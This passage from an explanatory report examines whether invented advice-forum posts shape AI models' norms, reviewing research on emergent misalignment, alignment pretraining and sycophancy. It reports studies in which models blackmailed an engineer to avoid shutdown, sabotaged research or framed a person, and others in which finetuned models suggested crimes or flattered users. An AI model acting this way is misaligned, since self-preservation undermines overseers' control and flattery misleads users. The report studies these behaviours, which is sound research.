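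Invented stories could also change how commenters respond to true ones. People who read enough stories in which a partner asks for a text and later installs a tracker may start to call the request itself a red flag. If they then recommended leaving in 30% of replies to mild cases, the overall share would be 33% even with no invented stories in the dataset, as high as with 400 invented stories in the table. Filtering out the fabricated posts wouldn't remove this effect, because the remaining replies would be sincere responses to true stories.

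#### How strong is each step?

Michet's examples and Chelsey's post about the girlfriend who fled suggest that hoaxers make ordinary disputes more extreme, though some of Valentine's stories were milder. Nobody has measured how often invented stories have a villain, so the 90% in the example is an assumption.

The next step, that commenters recommend leaving when a story is severe, is much more likely to be true. It fits the posts that *Recognition Without Authorization* selected, a large share of which involve controlling partners, and it would be strange if commenters responded differently.

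There is less evidence that models rely on mild cues. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues compared the words associated with the forum's verdicts to those associated with BERT's predictions. The forum cleared about 78% of posters who mentioned a parent, slightly above the 75% or so for all posts. BERT cleared 69% of those who mentioned a parent but, judging by its error rates, only about 56% overall. Mentioning a parent therefore made a much larger difference to BERT's predictions than to the forum's verdicts.

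Part of this exaggeration comes from forcing the model to choose between two answers, because a weak cue can decide many close cases the same way. BERT also couldn't read past the first 512 tokens of a post, so it sometimes had to classify a post without its ending. Current models don't have that limit. *Scruples* provides some evidence that crude shortcuts don't work, since a classifier that used only features of style, such as punctuation, did no better than one that ignored the text. To reach a low training loss, a model has to do more than count words, at least when the whole story is available.

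Nobody appears to have tested the most important step, which is whether invented stories with extreme villains make a model more likely to treat a mild cue as a sign of abuse, or to recommend cutting contact because of it. The BERT result makes this plausible for a weak model with incomplete information, but we can't tell from it how large the effect would be in a current assistant, which has also been trained in how to give advice. Observing how assistants respond today wouldn't settle the question, because an assistant that recommends leaving too often might have learned to do so from true stories.

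### The case for extreme stories

Extreme stories may instead teach a model where the boundaries of acceptable behaviour are. Almost everyone agrees that secretly tracking a partner's car is wrong, so the replies to the invented story consistently condemn it. Readers of a messy true story may disagree about the facts, the motives and which of several actions they are judging. If the model also trains on stories in which a boyfriend only asks for a text, it can learn that the tracker changes the verdict.

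Delphi provides some support for this. Jiang and colleagues compared training on simple actions, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included qualified ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the simple actions alone, even though it was a seventh of the size. Details that change a judgment seem to be especially useful for learning, and a writer can supply them whether or not the events happened.

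Being too slow to recognise danger is also harmful. Refinery29 (2021) interviewed a woman called Amber who left her boyfriend a couple of days after posting on r/relationship_advice. Thoughtful replies helped her decide, as did blunt ones such as "You have legs, now run woman!", and she felt relieved. One person's account can't show how often such advice turns out well, but a model that always recommended another conversation with the partner would fail people in abusive relationships.

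This argument is convincing for behaviour well past the boundary but less so for behaviour near it, because even a thousand stories about trackers don't show a model when a request for a text becomes controlling. To learn that, the model needs mild stories with replies that treat them as mild. It may need few of the extreme ones. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, which suggests that a model can learn the most obvious norms quickly and gains little from more stories about them.

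Whether extreme stories help or harm therefore depends on what else is in the dataset. An invented story about a tracker is a useful contrast when there are also plenty of ordinary quarrels. But a dataset that keeps only the highest-scoring posts may leave out many of the quarrels that ended in a conversation, giving the model much less to compare the story with.

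## Can an invented dilemma teach a sound norm?

AI companies now invent dilemmas to teach models how to behave. In most of the published experiments, this training made models better, which suggests that a dilemma isn't harmful just because it is invented. Some experiments also varied the dilemmas and the answers separately, which helps show how much each contributes.

### Invented requests for advice

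The closest case to an advice forum comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had found that Claude and other models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when given a reason to.

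Their most efficient training set consisted of invented conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant answers carefully. Claude wrote both sides. It drafted and revised each request, then drafted an answer and rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

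| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which an AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| 3 million tokens of invented advice requests | About 1% |
| The same, without revising the requests | 2% |
| The same, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Every version used invented dilemmas, and training on them with very good, revised answers nearly eliminated the misconduct. Passable first drafts hardly helped, even though Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. Leaving the requests unrevised made no clear difference, since the gap between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error.

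Explaining the reasons also made a large difference. If that holds for forum posts, a comment that explains its verdict should teach a model more than one that only says NTA. But these tests measured whether an AI commits blackmail, which is very different from whether it gives good advice about a sister's wedding.

OpenAI ran a cleaner comparison that changed only the reward, not the conversations. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model generate realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and education. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, based on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and standard data for the rest.

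This model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than a model that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. Its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. On one test of mental health, the subject closest to personal advice, the score rose from 0.385 to 0.479.

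Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same invented conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the original rewards had improved on seven. The invented situations therefore had no measurable benefit unless the training rewarded good answers to them.

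### Stories about well-behaved machines

In pretraining, a model learns to predict advice posts, and nobody scores its own answers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested invented text at this stage by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well or badly. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

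The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options and counted how often it picked the harmful one. The documents covered some of these scenarios but not others.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
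| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. By analogy, adding well-reasoned replies to a forum dataset might improve a model's norms more than deleting the hoaxes would.

The benefit persisted after training as an assistant. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good stories chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on the bad stories also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

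However, the effect may not extend far beyond such scenarios. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then training it to reason. The good and bad stories still had the expected effects on Tice and colleagues' own questions. On most tests of ordinary chat, the models trained on good and bad stories scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts on its own, average scores did not differ significantly.

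OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so a commercial assistant could turn out differently. But the invented stories about AI had little lasting effect, good or bad, on behavior in unfamiliar settings. Stories about wedding guests have even less to do with an assistant's own conduct.

### Bad answers to invented questions

Finetuning on bad advice can make a model behave badly on subjects the advice didn't cover, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that this effect depends on the answers the model is trained on. They had GPT-4o invent 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

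Finetuning on either kind of wrong answer produced emergent misalignment, with a slightly larger effect from the subtle errors, while finetuning on the correct answers produced none. After training on bad car advice, one model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The correct and wrong answers were given to the same questions, so the difference can't be due to the questions being invented.

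Other groups have found large effects with different models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models finetuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of character or tone. When they artificially strengthened one pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", the original GPT-4o misbehaved. Another of the ten most influential patterns responds to long passages of satirical bad advice on the web. They propose that a model learns such characters in pretraining, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make the bad answers easier to predict.

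This suggests that a parody thread could teach worse norms than a hoax. Readers fooled by a hoax usually reply in earnest, but the replies on r/AmITheAngel may be part of the joke. A dataset that includes them as ordinary advice would pair a satirical question with satirical answers. However, the model evidently has an internal pattern for this kind of satire, which might help it keep the joke separate from sincere advice.

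#### How robust is the effect?

Forum replies come from people, and the same researchers got a different result with human writing. They finetuned GPT-4o on human-written answers to maths problems, broader questions and answers, and code with security flaws. The flawed datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than sound ones, and did so inconsistently. Nearly all the misalignment came with garbled output, and it fell to under 1% when incoherence was kept below a modest limit. This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the question for forums because none of the datasets consisted of bad personal advice.

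Later studies also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually avoided it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found the two newest least susceptible, though newer models weren't always safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that retraining on good examples seemed to cure models almost at once, largely because those answers differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could become misaligned again.

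Some measured misalignment may be unrelated to bad advice. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that about 5% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after finetuning on harmless but unusual preferences, such as aesthetic ones. A rate of 4% or 5% after finetuning on bad advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice caused the misalignment, though a rate of 30% is well above this baseline.

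How the model encounters the advice may matter too. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into a Gemini model's prompt, without any training. The model gave misaligned answers to broader questions less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as documents to consult, but the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as earlier answers for the model to continue. Several other models showed no difference. If training works similarly, a bad Reddit reply would do less harm on a web page in pretraining than as an answer to imitate in a finetuning set like TuringAdvice.

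### Popular posts as training data

Real posts can also make a model worse. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four fairly small models on posts from Twitter (now X). Their "junk" set contained posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control set contained posts of over 100 tokens with no responses. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens.

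The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3 8B, including results for mixtures of the two sets. Higher scores are better for reasoning but worse for compliance with harmful requests.

| Share of junk | Science reasoning | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 88.8 |

Even the control posts raised compliance from its initial 61.4, so some of the damage comes from training on tweets of any kind. Part of the rest comes from the tweets' length, which can't be used to predict the effect of advice posts because they are usually much longer.

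The effect of popularity is more relevant, since dataset builders often select posts by votes. When Xing and colleagues varied popularity without selecting by length, popular tweets lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points. Selecting by length alone lowered it by 10.0. The researchers did not check whether the tweets were true, and popular tweets are very different from popular posts about family feuds, but the result is a reason to doubt that votes are a safe measure of quality.

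### How large a dose is an advice forum?

These experiments used far more concentrated doses than most models would get from fabricated posts.

| Experiment | Stage | Amount | Share of the data at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | Pretraining | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 1% |
| Tice and colleagues, late addition | End of pretraining | 500 million tokens | Half |
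| OpenAI's stories | Separate stage after pretraining | 340 million tokens | All |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Not given | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, health | Finetuning | 1,500 bad answers | 25% |
| Xing and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 1.2 million tokens | Up to 100% |

If a post averages 500 tokens and a comment 50, a year of r/AmItheAsshole at its 2020 volume (134,915 posts, with about 80 comments each) comes to roughly 600 million tokens. That would be 0.2% of a 300-billion-token training corpus and 0.006% of a 10-trillion-token one.

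If a tenth of the posts were fabricated, their threads would make up 0.02% of the smaller corpus, a fiftieth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. If there were ten times as much forum text and 37% of it were fabricated, the share would be about 0.7%. The same extreme assumptions would give 0.02% in the larger corpus. Tice and colleagues also wrote nearly 3,000 documents for each scenario, while forum hoaxes are spread over many plots.

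A developer who adds forum posts late in training could get a stronger effect from each post. Tice and colleagues tested a late addition that used less than a tenth as much invented text as their full treatment. After assistant training, the model with the late addition made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given the full treatment.

The share of bad advice could be much higher in finetuning, where advice posts may make up the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. If a tenth of posts were fabricated, replies to them could not bring the share of bad answers to 25% on their own, even if all of them were harmful. A forum could easily reach 25% if its replies to true stories were often harmful.

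Staying below the threshold does not guarantee safety, however. The toxic persona pattern was already more active at 5%. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that training on a random 5% of about 5,900 bad answers, roughly 295 examples, misaligned a model about as much as training on the full set. They did not mix in any good answers, so the result shows how few examples are enough when all of them are bad. The effect also depended on which examples they chose. One selection of 5% led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and another only 20%.

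Mixing good answers into the training data can reduce the misalignment caused by bad ones, but may not eliminate it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), mixing bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat left negligible misalignment in five of six models. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on a mix could appear aligned until a prompt resembled the bad examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

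An advice forum also has a recognisable style. A model that generally behaves well might give worse advice to someone who pastes in a long first-person account ending "Am I the asshole?", because the account resembles the threads with the worst replies. Testers who use only short, neutral questions would miss this problem.

### Would a model distrust an invented story?

Recognising that a training story is invented may not much reduce what a capable model learns from it. The earlier evidence on warnings gives some reason to think this is true for facts. It may also be true for norms, since people learn from fables without believing that the animals spoke.

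Anthropic's work supports the view that an invented dilemma can teach a sound norm. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and it misbehaved less in their tests. The stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, stories combined with documents about the constitution lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories reduced the misbehavior.

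The format of invented material may affect whether a model treats it as true. When the same researchers turned documents about Claude's values into conversations, the model learned the facts less well. They suspect the model instead learned that the assistant makes things up when users ask about it. A fabricated advice post poses less of this risk in pretraining because its narrator is a Reddit user, not the assistant.

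A model that recognizes training dilemmas as invented could later answer real users badly. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. A user who describes a real but lurid family feud might likewise get an answer suited to fiction. OpenAI raises a related concern about its own results, that training on invented scenarios may make models better at noticing tests instead of better behaved. These experiments did not test either possibility directly.

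### When AI-written posts return to training

Models already learn from advice written by other models, and they will do so more as forums fill with AI-written posts. Xing and colleagues summarise earlier research on *model collapse*, in which training on generated text makes a model forget rare cases. On an advice forum, the rare cases include minority views, such as when one commenter in five thinks a bride was in the wrong and most of the others side with her.

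A simple model shows how views could narrow. Suppose that 80% of people's replies to some kind of dilemma favour the poster. A chatbot that prefers likely answers will exaggerate this majority. If the majority's share of its training replies is $x$, let the chatbot side with it at the rate

$$s(x) = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

which turns 80% into 94%. If chatbots write a share $m$ of the replies in the next corpus and people write the rest, the majority's new share is

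$$x' = 0.8(1-m) + m\,s(x)$$

Repeating this until the numbers settle gives the following.

| Replies that chatbots write | Majority view, in the long run | Minority view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 11.6% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The top row uses the AI share of Reddit replies in Pangram's data, and the next row uses the AI share of posts. At present, people write nearly all the answers, even to AI-written dilemmas, and their disagreement keeps the range of views fairly wide. That range would narrow faster in a dataset of top-scoring replies if voters favour machine-like comments, as they seem to on r/relationship_advice. It would also narrow faster if commenters began to take their opinions from chatbots, because the 80% would rise.

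The formula for $s$ is an assumption, and a chatbot that laid out both sides would not narrow the range of opinion. Feedback also isn't always harmful. Claude improved after training on answers it had written itself, but Anthropic first had it revise them against a written standard, and forum posts don't go through that step. The tests in that work counted misconduct, so a model could pass all of them and still give everyone the same opinion about whether to invite an estranged father to a wedding.

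### The dilemma or the answer?

For teaching norms, the quality of the answer matters more than whether the dilemma happened. Models improved when trained on good answers to invented questions and got worse when trained on bad answers to the same questions. Changing the reward removed the benefit of OpenAI's conversations.

None of these experiments included real people's dilemmas paired with equally good answers, so true stories might still teach norms better. Real problems contain awkward details that a generator may leave out, and those details can determine what a fair answer is. A dataset builder who can't verify the stories can still check whether each reply suits its story.

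## Do today's assistants give advice the way the forums do?

In tests on forum posts, most assistants are more lenient towards the poster than the commenters were, and limited evidence suggests that they are also more cautious about recommending breakups. These differences suggest that assistants haven't simply absorbed the forums' norms, but the forums may still have influenced them. Developers train assistants further after pretraining, which could hide or overwrite what they learned from the posts.

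### Verdicts on posters the forum blamed

*Social sycophancy* is a model's tendency to validate users and take their side more than the case warrants. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for it. One part consists of 4,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. The top comment blamed the poster in half of them and cleared the poster in the other half. Eight models gave each post a one-word verdict (YTA or NTA) and wrote an ordinary reply, which GPT-4o classified.

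In one post, a group of friends found no bins in a park and left their bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The forum answered YTA because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from a park without bins. GPT-4o answered NTA and praised the poster's intention to clean up.

The table gives results for four of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Cleared posters the forum blamed: one word | Full reply | Blamed posters the forum cleared: one word | Full reply |
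|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 5% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 46% | 15% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 38% | 21% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 26% | 47% | 37% |
| Average of eight | 44% | 40% | 25% | 26% |

GPT-4o's one-word verdicts were lenient. It cleared half of the people the forum blamed and blamed hardly anyone the forum cleared. Gemini was harsher than the forum. On average the models were lenient, but they also blamed many people the forum had cleared, so part of the problem is that they predicted the forum's verdicts poorly.

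In a larger study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts, all from people the forum had blamed. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. *Science* published the study in 2026, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the same figure for the published version. This figure alone doesn't show whether the models were lenient or just guessing, since random guessing would clear 50% of posters. Telling the two apart would require also testing posts that the forum cleared.

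It is also unclear how well the figure describes the advice users see. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reanalysed the released data and reports that the verdicts and the open-ended advice came from separate requests, and that three of the models, including GPT-5, have only verdicts. An average over all 11 models must therefore depend partly on one-word answers. As the table shows, GPT-4o's answers were much less lenient when they could include an explanation.

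Newer models still often disagree with the forum. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on posts from the same at-fault set. Of the roughly 1,900 posts with a usable human comment, the models agreed with the forum that the poster was at fault on 949, 869 and 975 respectively, or about half. Some of the other replies may have given a mixed verdict instead of clearing the poster.

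### Flattery or a different opinion?

A model that clears a user of blame might be flattering them, or it might give the same verdict on a stranger. Researchers can tell which by presenting the same story once as the user's own and once as someone else's.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models on 200 posts. They first asked each model, in five different wordings, to comment on an unnamed narrator's actions, and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the post by itself, as if the user had written it.

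The models' verdicts varied widely, even about strangers. Qwen 2.5 blamed the narrator in 58% of posts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Li and colleagues note that Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) also found low agreement between models on moral judgments. If the models had all accurately copied one forum's verdicts, they should agree more than this.

The models were less critical when the narrator was presented as the user. Claude dropped 27.7% of its critical verdicts (52 of 188 posts) and never changed a verdict in the other direction. Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when judging a narrator, but told the user only that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely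 raised the rate of dropped verdicts by another 12.9 percentage points on average.

Isley and colleagues found almost no such effect in the newest models. They rewrote posts so that the poster became "Person A", collected a reply to each version, and had another model judge which reply assigned the poster less fault. Their score is

$$S = P(\text{reply to the user is softer}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{same verdict})$$

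so 0.5 means that the model is no softer on users than on strangers overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. A score of 0.5 could hide changes in both directions that cancel out, but it rules out a consistent tilt towards the user on these posts.

The models may have improved between the two studies, but the methods also differ. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation in one condition and sent only the post in the other, and they counted any reply that didn't imply wrongdoing as clearing the user. A model that criticized the user when asked for an evaluation, but otherwise offered sympathy and no verdict, would therefore appear to have reversed its verdict. Their result is a good measure of how much criticism users miss by not asking for it. Isley and colleagues' comparison better tests whether a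 model changes its verdict to suit the user.

If the newest models are about as lenient towards strangers as towards users, most of their disagreement with the forum is not flattery, and some of it may be reasonable. Isley and colleagues also showed 200 people posts whose author a commenter or a model had blamed. Even when Reddit's top comment and the model agreed that the poster was in the wrong, participants said the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. They would probably have disagreed more often on posts where the model and the forum were split. A model that matched ordinary American opinion would therefore still say that many of the posters in these benchmarks were not in the wrong.

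#### A woman on the other side

A model's verdict also depends on who else is in the story. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 posts about two-person conflicts, each in all four gender combinations. Four other models then judged the rewritten posts and cleared the poster in 75% to 96% of verdicts. This again looks more lenient than the forum, though the study included only posts on which commenters largely agreed.

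Making the poster a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to be worth the cost. All four models cleared a male narrator when the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

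These odds ratios make the bias sound bigger than it is in practice. Changing someone's gender changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, some of them in men's favour, and the net shift towards women was only 2% to 5% of comparisons. This net shift is close to the uncertain 3-point gap between men and women in the best-matched forum stories.

The models could have picked up this pattern from the forum. In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues found that models were more likely to blame at-fault posters who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The researchers say the forum's verdicts already lean this way and the models exaggerate it. But models could also have learned to be protective of women from plenty of other text, and neither study traces the bias to its source.

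### Where the leniency enters training

Most assistants are available only in finished form, which makes it hard to tell what each training stage contributed. The developers of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (which is built on a Llama base model), released copies from several stages. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested these copies on ELEPHANT and two other benchmarks.

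The table shows how often replies to at-fault posters validated the poster's feelings or perspective. "Base" means after pretraining, and *supervised finetuning* is further training on example requests and answers. The percentages cover only replies that a judging model rated coherent and relevant.

| Model | Base replies that were usable | Base | After supervised finetuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
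| SmolLM3 | 32% | 14.4% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 15% | 19.6% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 45% | 18.0% | 58.9% | 52.7% |

Human commenters validated the poster in 6.7% of cases. The base models were much closer to this rate than the finished assistants were, but most of their replies were unusable. Including those replies lowers SmolLM3's base rate to 6.8%, almost exactly the human rate, mainly because garbled replies rarely validate the poster. SmolLM3 also went through another training stage between the base and finetuned copies, so finetuning alone may not explain its whole increase. Still, the other two models showed similar increases, so finetuning is the most likely main cause.

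In these models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons across all three benchmarks, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered validation of at-fault posters in two cases and raised it in one. Many researchers had blamed preference training for sycophancy, on the theory that people reward flattering answers. It could still have contributed indirectly, because other companies' finished assistants wrote much of the finetuning data.

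Reddit's votes seem an unlikely source of the flattery. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, then measured how strongly different training texts activated it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit votes as preferences, scored lower than both the finetuning data and the preference data of all three models. But the dataset contains relatively few personal dilemmas, so its score is only weak evidence about votes on r/relationship_advice.

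Validating a poster is also different from taking their side, since a reply can acknowledge that they felt hurt and still say that they behaved badly. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments more tactfully, 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, but the rewrites' sycophancy scores rose sharply. Participants rated the tactful versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Part of the rise in the table could therefore come from greater tact.

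#### Did later training hide the forum's norms or replace them?

One-word verdicts are a poor test of what pretraining taught, because each base model largely repeated a single verdict. On posts where the forum blamed the poster, SmolLM3 answered NTA 0.2% of the time, OLMo 3 99.7% and the Llama base model 80.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that these models were favouring a label, not judging the story. SmolLM3's rise to 81.7% after finetuning therefore doesn't show that it went from judging harshly to judging leniently. Finetuning didn't always remove the bias towards one label, since the finished Tülu 3 answered NTA on 99.4% of these posts.

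A base model that always gives the same answer may still have learned something about the forum's norms. Suppose it gives NTA a probability of 95% after a story about a blameless narrator and 70% after one about a cruel narrator. It has learned something about blame, but it will say NTA both times if it always gives the more likely answer. The researchers also prompted the base models with a plain question-and-answer format, which may not have brought out what they had learned from Reddit threads. These results can't show how much of the forum's norms the base models had learned, so they can't show whether later training removed those norms.

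There is some evidence that later training hides critical judgments without removing them. The models tested by Li and colleagues criticised many actions when the narrator was a stranger but not when it was the user, so they were clearly still able to make the criticism.

But those hidden judgments may not be the forum's. If a model had learned the forum's norms and politeness only hid them, asking for blunt advice should make its verdicts match the forum's better. In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, "even if critical". Llama 4 Scout then cleared only 8% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, down from 34%, but it blamed 77% of those whom the forum had cleared, up from 38%. Its overall accuracy fell from 64% to 57%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 72% to 75%. The request mostly made the models blame more people, whether or not the forum had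 blamed them.

### Do chatbots tell people to break up?

Mere Orthodoxy, the Christian magazine that wrote about the breakup chart, expected chatbots to pick up r/relationship_advice's tendency to recommend breakups. The second part of ELEPHANT is indirect evidence against this. It contains 3,027 open-ended questions about topics such as romance, loneliness and emotional fatigue, with human answers, many of them popular Reddit replies.

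Cheng and colleagues counted how often an answer suggested only ways of coping or thinking, and nothing that would materially change the user's situation. An example is telling someone who might need to leave a toxic relationship to take deep breaths or talk things over. Models gave such answers 53% of the time and people 17%. The models' rate was higher for romantic relationships than for the other subjects.

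One user wrote about a boyfriend who had started vaping and seemed to lie about everything. A human replied "End it", partly because the boyfriend was stealing the user's medication. GPT-4o recommended communicating openly and encouraging him to get professional help.

That is the opposite of what the magazine predicted, but the study didn't count how often either group recommended leaving. Suggesting a conversation may also be the right advice. The human advisers in the comparison may recommend breakups too readily, so a chatbot could recommend fewer than they do and still recommend too many. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones could behave differently.

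A chatbot could also harm a relationship without mentioning a breakup. In the study that *Science* later published, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly.

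The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect. A commenter who writes "YTA" at least makes the poster consider the other side. However, the experiment measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it doesn't show that any couple separated because of the advice. It also compared two chatbots with each other, not with having no chatbot.

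### What invented posts do to these benchmarks

ELEPHANT's r/AmItheAsshole posts come from earlier collections, one of them published in 2020, and its builders could not confirm that the events happened. The forum's verdicts are still usable as labels, because the verdicts and the models' responses are both based on the story as told. For example, praising someone for leaving rubbish in a tree is the same mistake whether or not the story is true.

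Fabricated stories are especially unlikely to distort comparisons that use the same story twice. If a model blames a stranger but clears a user for identical behaviour, fabrication can't explain the difference. It also can't explain the verdicts that changed when only a character's gender did.

Overall averages are more vulnerable, because invented cases may be easier or harder than true ones. A hoaxer who wants to provoke readers might invent a narrator so awful that any model would blame them. Another might write an apparently reasonable narrator with a subtle fault. Let $f$ be the invented share of the benchmark, $e_i$ the share of invented posters that models clear, and $e_t$ the share of true ones. The 51% average then gives

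$$e_t = \frac{0.51 - f e_i}{1-f}$$

The table uses the range of invented shares from earlier in the report, with two assumed values for $e_i$.

| Invented share of the benchmark | True posters cleared, if models clear 20% of invented ones | If models clear 80% of invented ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 52% | 50% |
| 10% | 54% | 48% |
| 37% | 69% | 34% |

The headline figure barely changes if few of the posts are invented, but it could be badly wrong in either direction if many are. The share of invented posts may also differ between at-fault posts and the forum as a whole, because some hoaxers aim for sympathy and others for outrage. In benchmarks built from recent posts, a model may also have written some of the stories. GPT-4o wrote the August 2024 story to attract NTA verdicts, so an NTA verdict from GPT-4o on that story would be little evidence that it understands human norms.

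#### Could models have memorised the verdicts?

Another difficulty is that models may have trained on the old threads that researchers use to test them. In *ChatGPT Giving Relationship Advice*, Hou, Leach and Huang (2024) looked for signs of this using 13,138 posts from r/relationships. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rank the comments on each post by reliability, and compared its ranking with the comments' scores. Most of the posts came from before the model's training cutoff in September 2021, but 1,009 came from after it. They relied on the board's moderators to keep out fabricated stories.

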